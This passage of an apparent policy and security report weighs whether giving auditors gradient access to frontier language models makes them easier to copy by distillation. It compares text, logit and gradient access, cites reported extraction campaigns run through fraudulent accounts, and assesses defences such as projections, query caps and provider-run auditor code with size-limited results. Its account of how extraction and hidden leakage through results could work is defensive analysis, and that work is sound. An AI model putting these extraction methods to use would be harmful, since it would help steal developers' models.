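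If gradients make each token more informative, they act like a larger $D$ and leave the term in $N$ unchanged. Suppose that $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and both terms are 0.2 nats. If gradients made each token as informative as ten, the term in $D$ would halve to 0.1 nats and the reducible loss would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 nats. For a small student with plenty of data, the term in $N$ might be 0.4 nats and the term in $D$ only 0.02. The same improvement would then reduce the total only from 0.42 to 0.41 nats. These values are illustrative, and Busbridge and colleagues did not test gradient matching.

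Busbridge and colleagues also found that a better teacher can eventually produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. As teachers improved, students' predictions diverged further from their teachers' predictions. They attribute the gap to the student's ability to learn as well as its size. If a small student already matches a frontier model's probabilities poorly, it would probably match the model's gradients even less well.

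Computing power is another limit. Anthropic says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. Matching gradients roughly doubles the computation per training step, so a thief with a fixed amount of computing power would have to train on about half as much text. Gradient matching would help only if the gradients improved the copy more than the lost text would have.

Gradients would therefore be most useful to someone with a large student model and plenty of computing power but few queries. The accused companies may have had the model and the computing power, but they also obtained millions of queries. A small group with few chips would be limited by its own student model long before it needed 28.8 million exchanges. Strict query limits could give a well-funded thief more reason to want a gradient with each query.

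Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data or compute, distillation can't produce a lower loss than ordinary training. That loss measures how well a student predicts real text, not how faithfully it copies the teacher or how well it works as an agent.

### The three kinds of access compared

The table compares text, full logits, and logits with one gradient. The number of queries is the same for each, except where an entry gives a saving. "Inferred" means the entry follows from a calculation or from related evidence.

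| Question | Text | Full logits | Logits with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from 2,048 tokens, 1.5-billion-parameter model | about 730 bytes (inferred) | at most 6.3 million bytes (inferred) | at most 12.6 million bytes (inferred) |
| Queries to copy a small image classifier | does not apply | baseline, using probabilities (measured) | 10 to 1,000 times fewer in most tests (measured) |
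| Average score of a six-layer BERT student | unknown | 83.1 (measured) | 83.5 (measured) |
| Distillation with models of over a billion parameters | improves existing models (inferred from the campaigns) | beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute (measured) | unknown |
| Quality of a copy of a frontier model | unknown, despite up to 28.8 million exchanges | unknown | unknown |

Zhao and colleagues write in their survey of model extraction that current theoretical frameworks can't quantify how easily a model can be copied under different constraints.

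The benefit of training a student on a teacher's logits instead of its text is poorly measured. Busbridge and colleagues compare students trained on a teacher's probabilities with models trained on ordinary text, but a thief would choose between the teacher's probabilities and text that the teacher wrote. An experiment on gradients should include students trained on each of these, or it could attribute to gradients a gain that logits alone would give.

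### Ways to limit the exposure

The danger also depends on what leaves the provider's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts to rate the risks of different kinds of access. It rates the risk of model theft as medium for queries and high for reading a model's internals, where the danger is that someone takes the weights or the design directly. The report describes its ratings as indicative and doesn't rate gradient access separately.

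**Returning raw gradients** to the user is the only arrangement on this list that researchers have directly tested for its effect on copying. It made small image classifiers much easier to copy, and smoothing the gradients did not reliably protect them.

**Projections.** A provider could instead return the slope along a few directions. This protects little if the user can choose the directions or if they change with each query. In the toy network, the cat score's slope is 4 along $(1,1)$ and 2 along $(1,-1)$. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, which gives the full gradient, $(3,1)$. A student may not need to reconstruct the full gradient, since Amin and colleagues' molecular students learned well from one random row of the Hessian at a time. Fixed directions reveal less but are also less useful for finding token swaps. For that purpose, a provider could return a short list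 of promising swaps without their slopes.

A suitable cap on queries is hard to choose because nobody knows how many gradient queries it takes to make a useful copy of a language model. On small classifiers, 10 to 100 were enough. A time limit can't replace a cap. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a week allows about 4.5 million exchanges at the rate of the Alibaba-linked campaign.

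A cap could also prevent legitimate work. An auditor who runs a 500-step search on each of 1,000 prompts needs 500,000 gradient queries, more than three times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. But those queries would cluster around 1,000 prompts, and a student model should learn less from near-duplicates than from 500,000 different texts. A provider could therefore cap the number of distinct prompts and allow many small variations of each.

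Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors write and develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then send the code to the provider. The provider runs it on the real model and returns only the results. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked in a similar way, letting customers retrain a model without receiving its weights.

This suits many uses of gradients, because the researcher ultimately wants a prompt that makes the model fail or a score for each component. But malicious code could hide gradients or weights in its results, so the provider has to limit the size of the results as well as inspect them. If each result is at most 10 kilobytes, copying the 200 gigabytes of a 100-billion-parameter model would take 20 million runs, while copying a single gradient of 6.3 million bytes would take 630 runs. Casper and colleagues say that designing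 a comprehensive, flexible and secure API remains an open research problem.

| Arrangement | What could still leak | Tested against copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | the full gradient for every query | yes, on small image classifiers |
| A few projections | the full gradient, if directions vary and queries repeat | no |
| Capped queries | full gradients, up to the cap | only indirectly, from accuracy at different query counts |
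| Code run by the provider | whatever fits in the results | no |

Providers can also choose who gets access. Bucknall and Trager propose giving the most sensitive access only to more trusted researchers. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting, session logs and contracts that forbid collecting data for distillation. The reported campaigns relied on tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, which would not work against a programme open only to a few named organisations, though stolen credentials would still be a risk. Auditors could do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises, just as nuclear inspectors work on site.

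A provider could test any of these arrangements without risking its own model. It could serve an open model in the same way and ask one team to copy it with gradients and another with logits alone.
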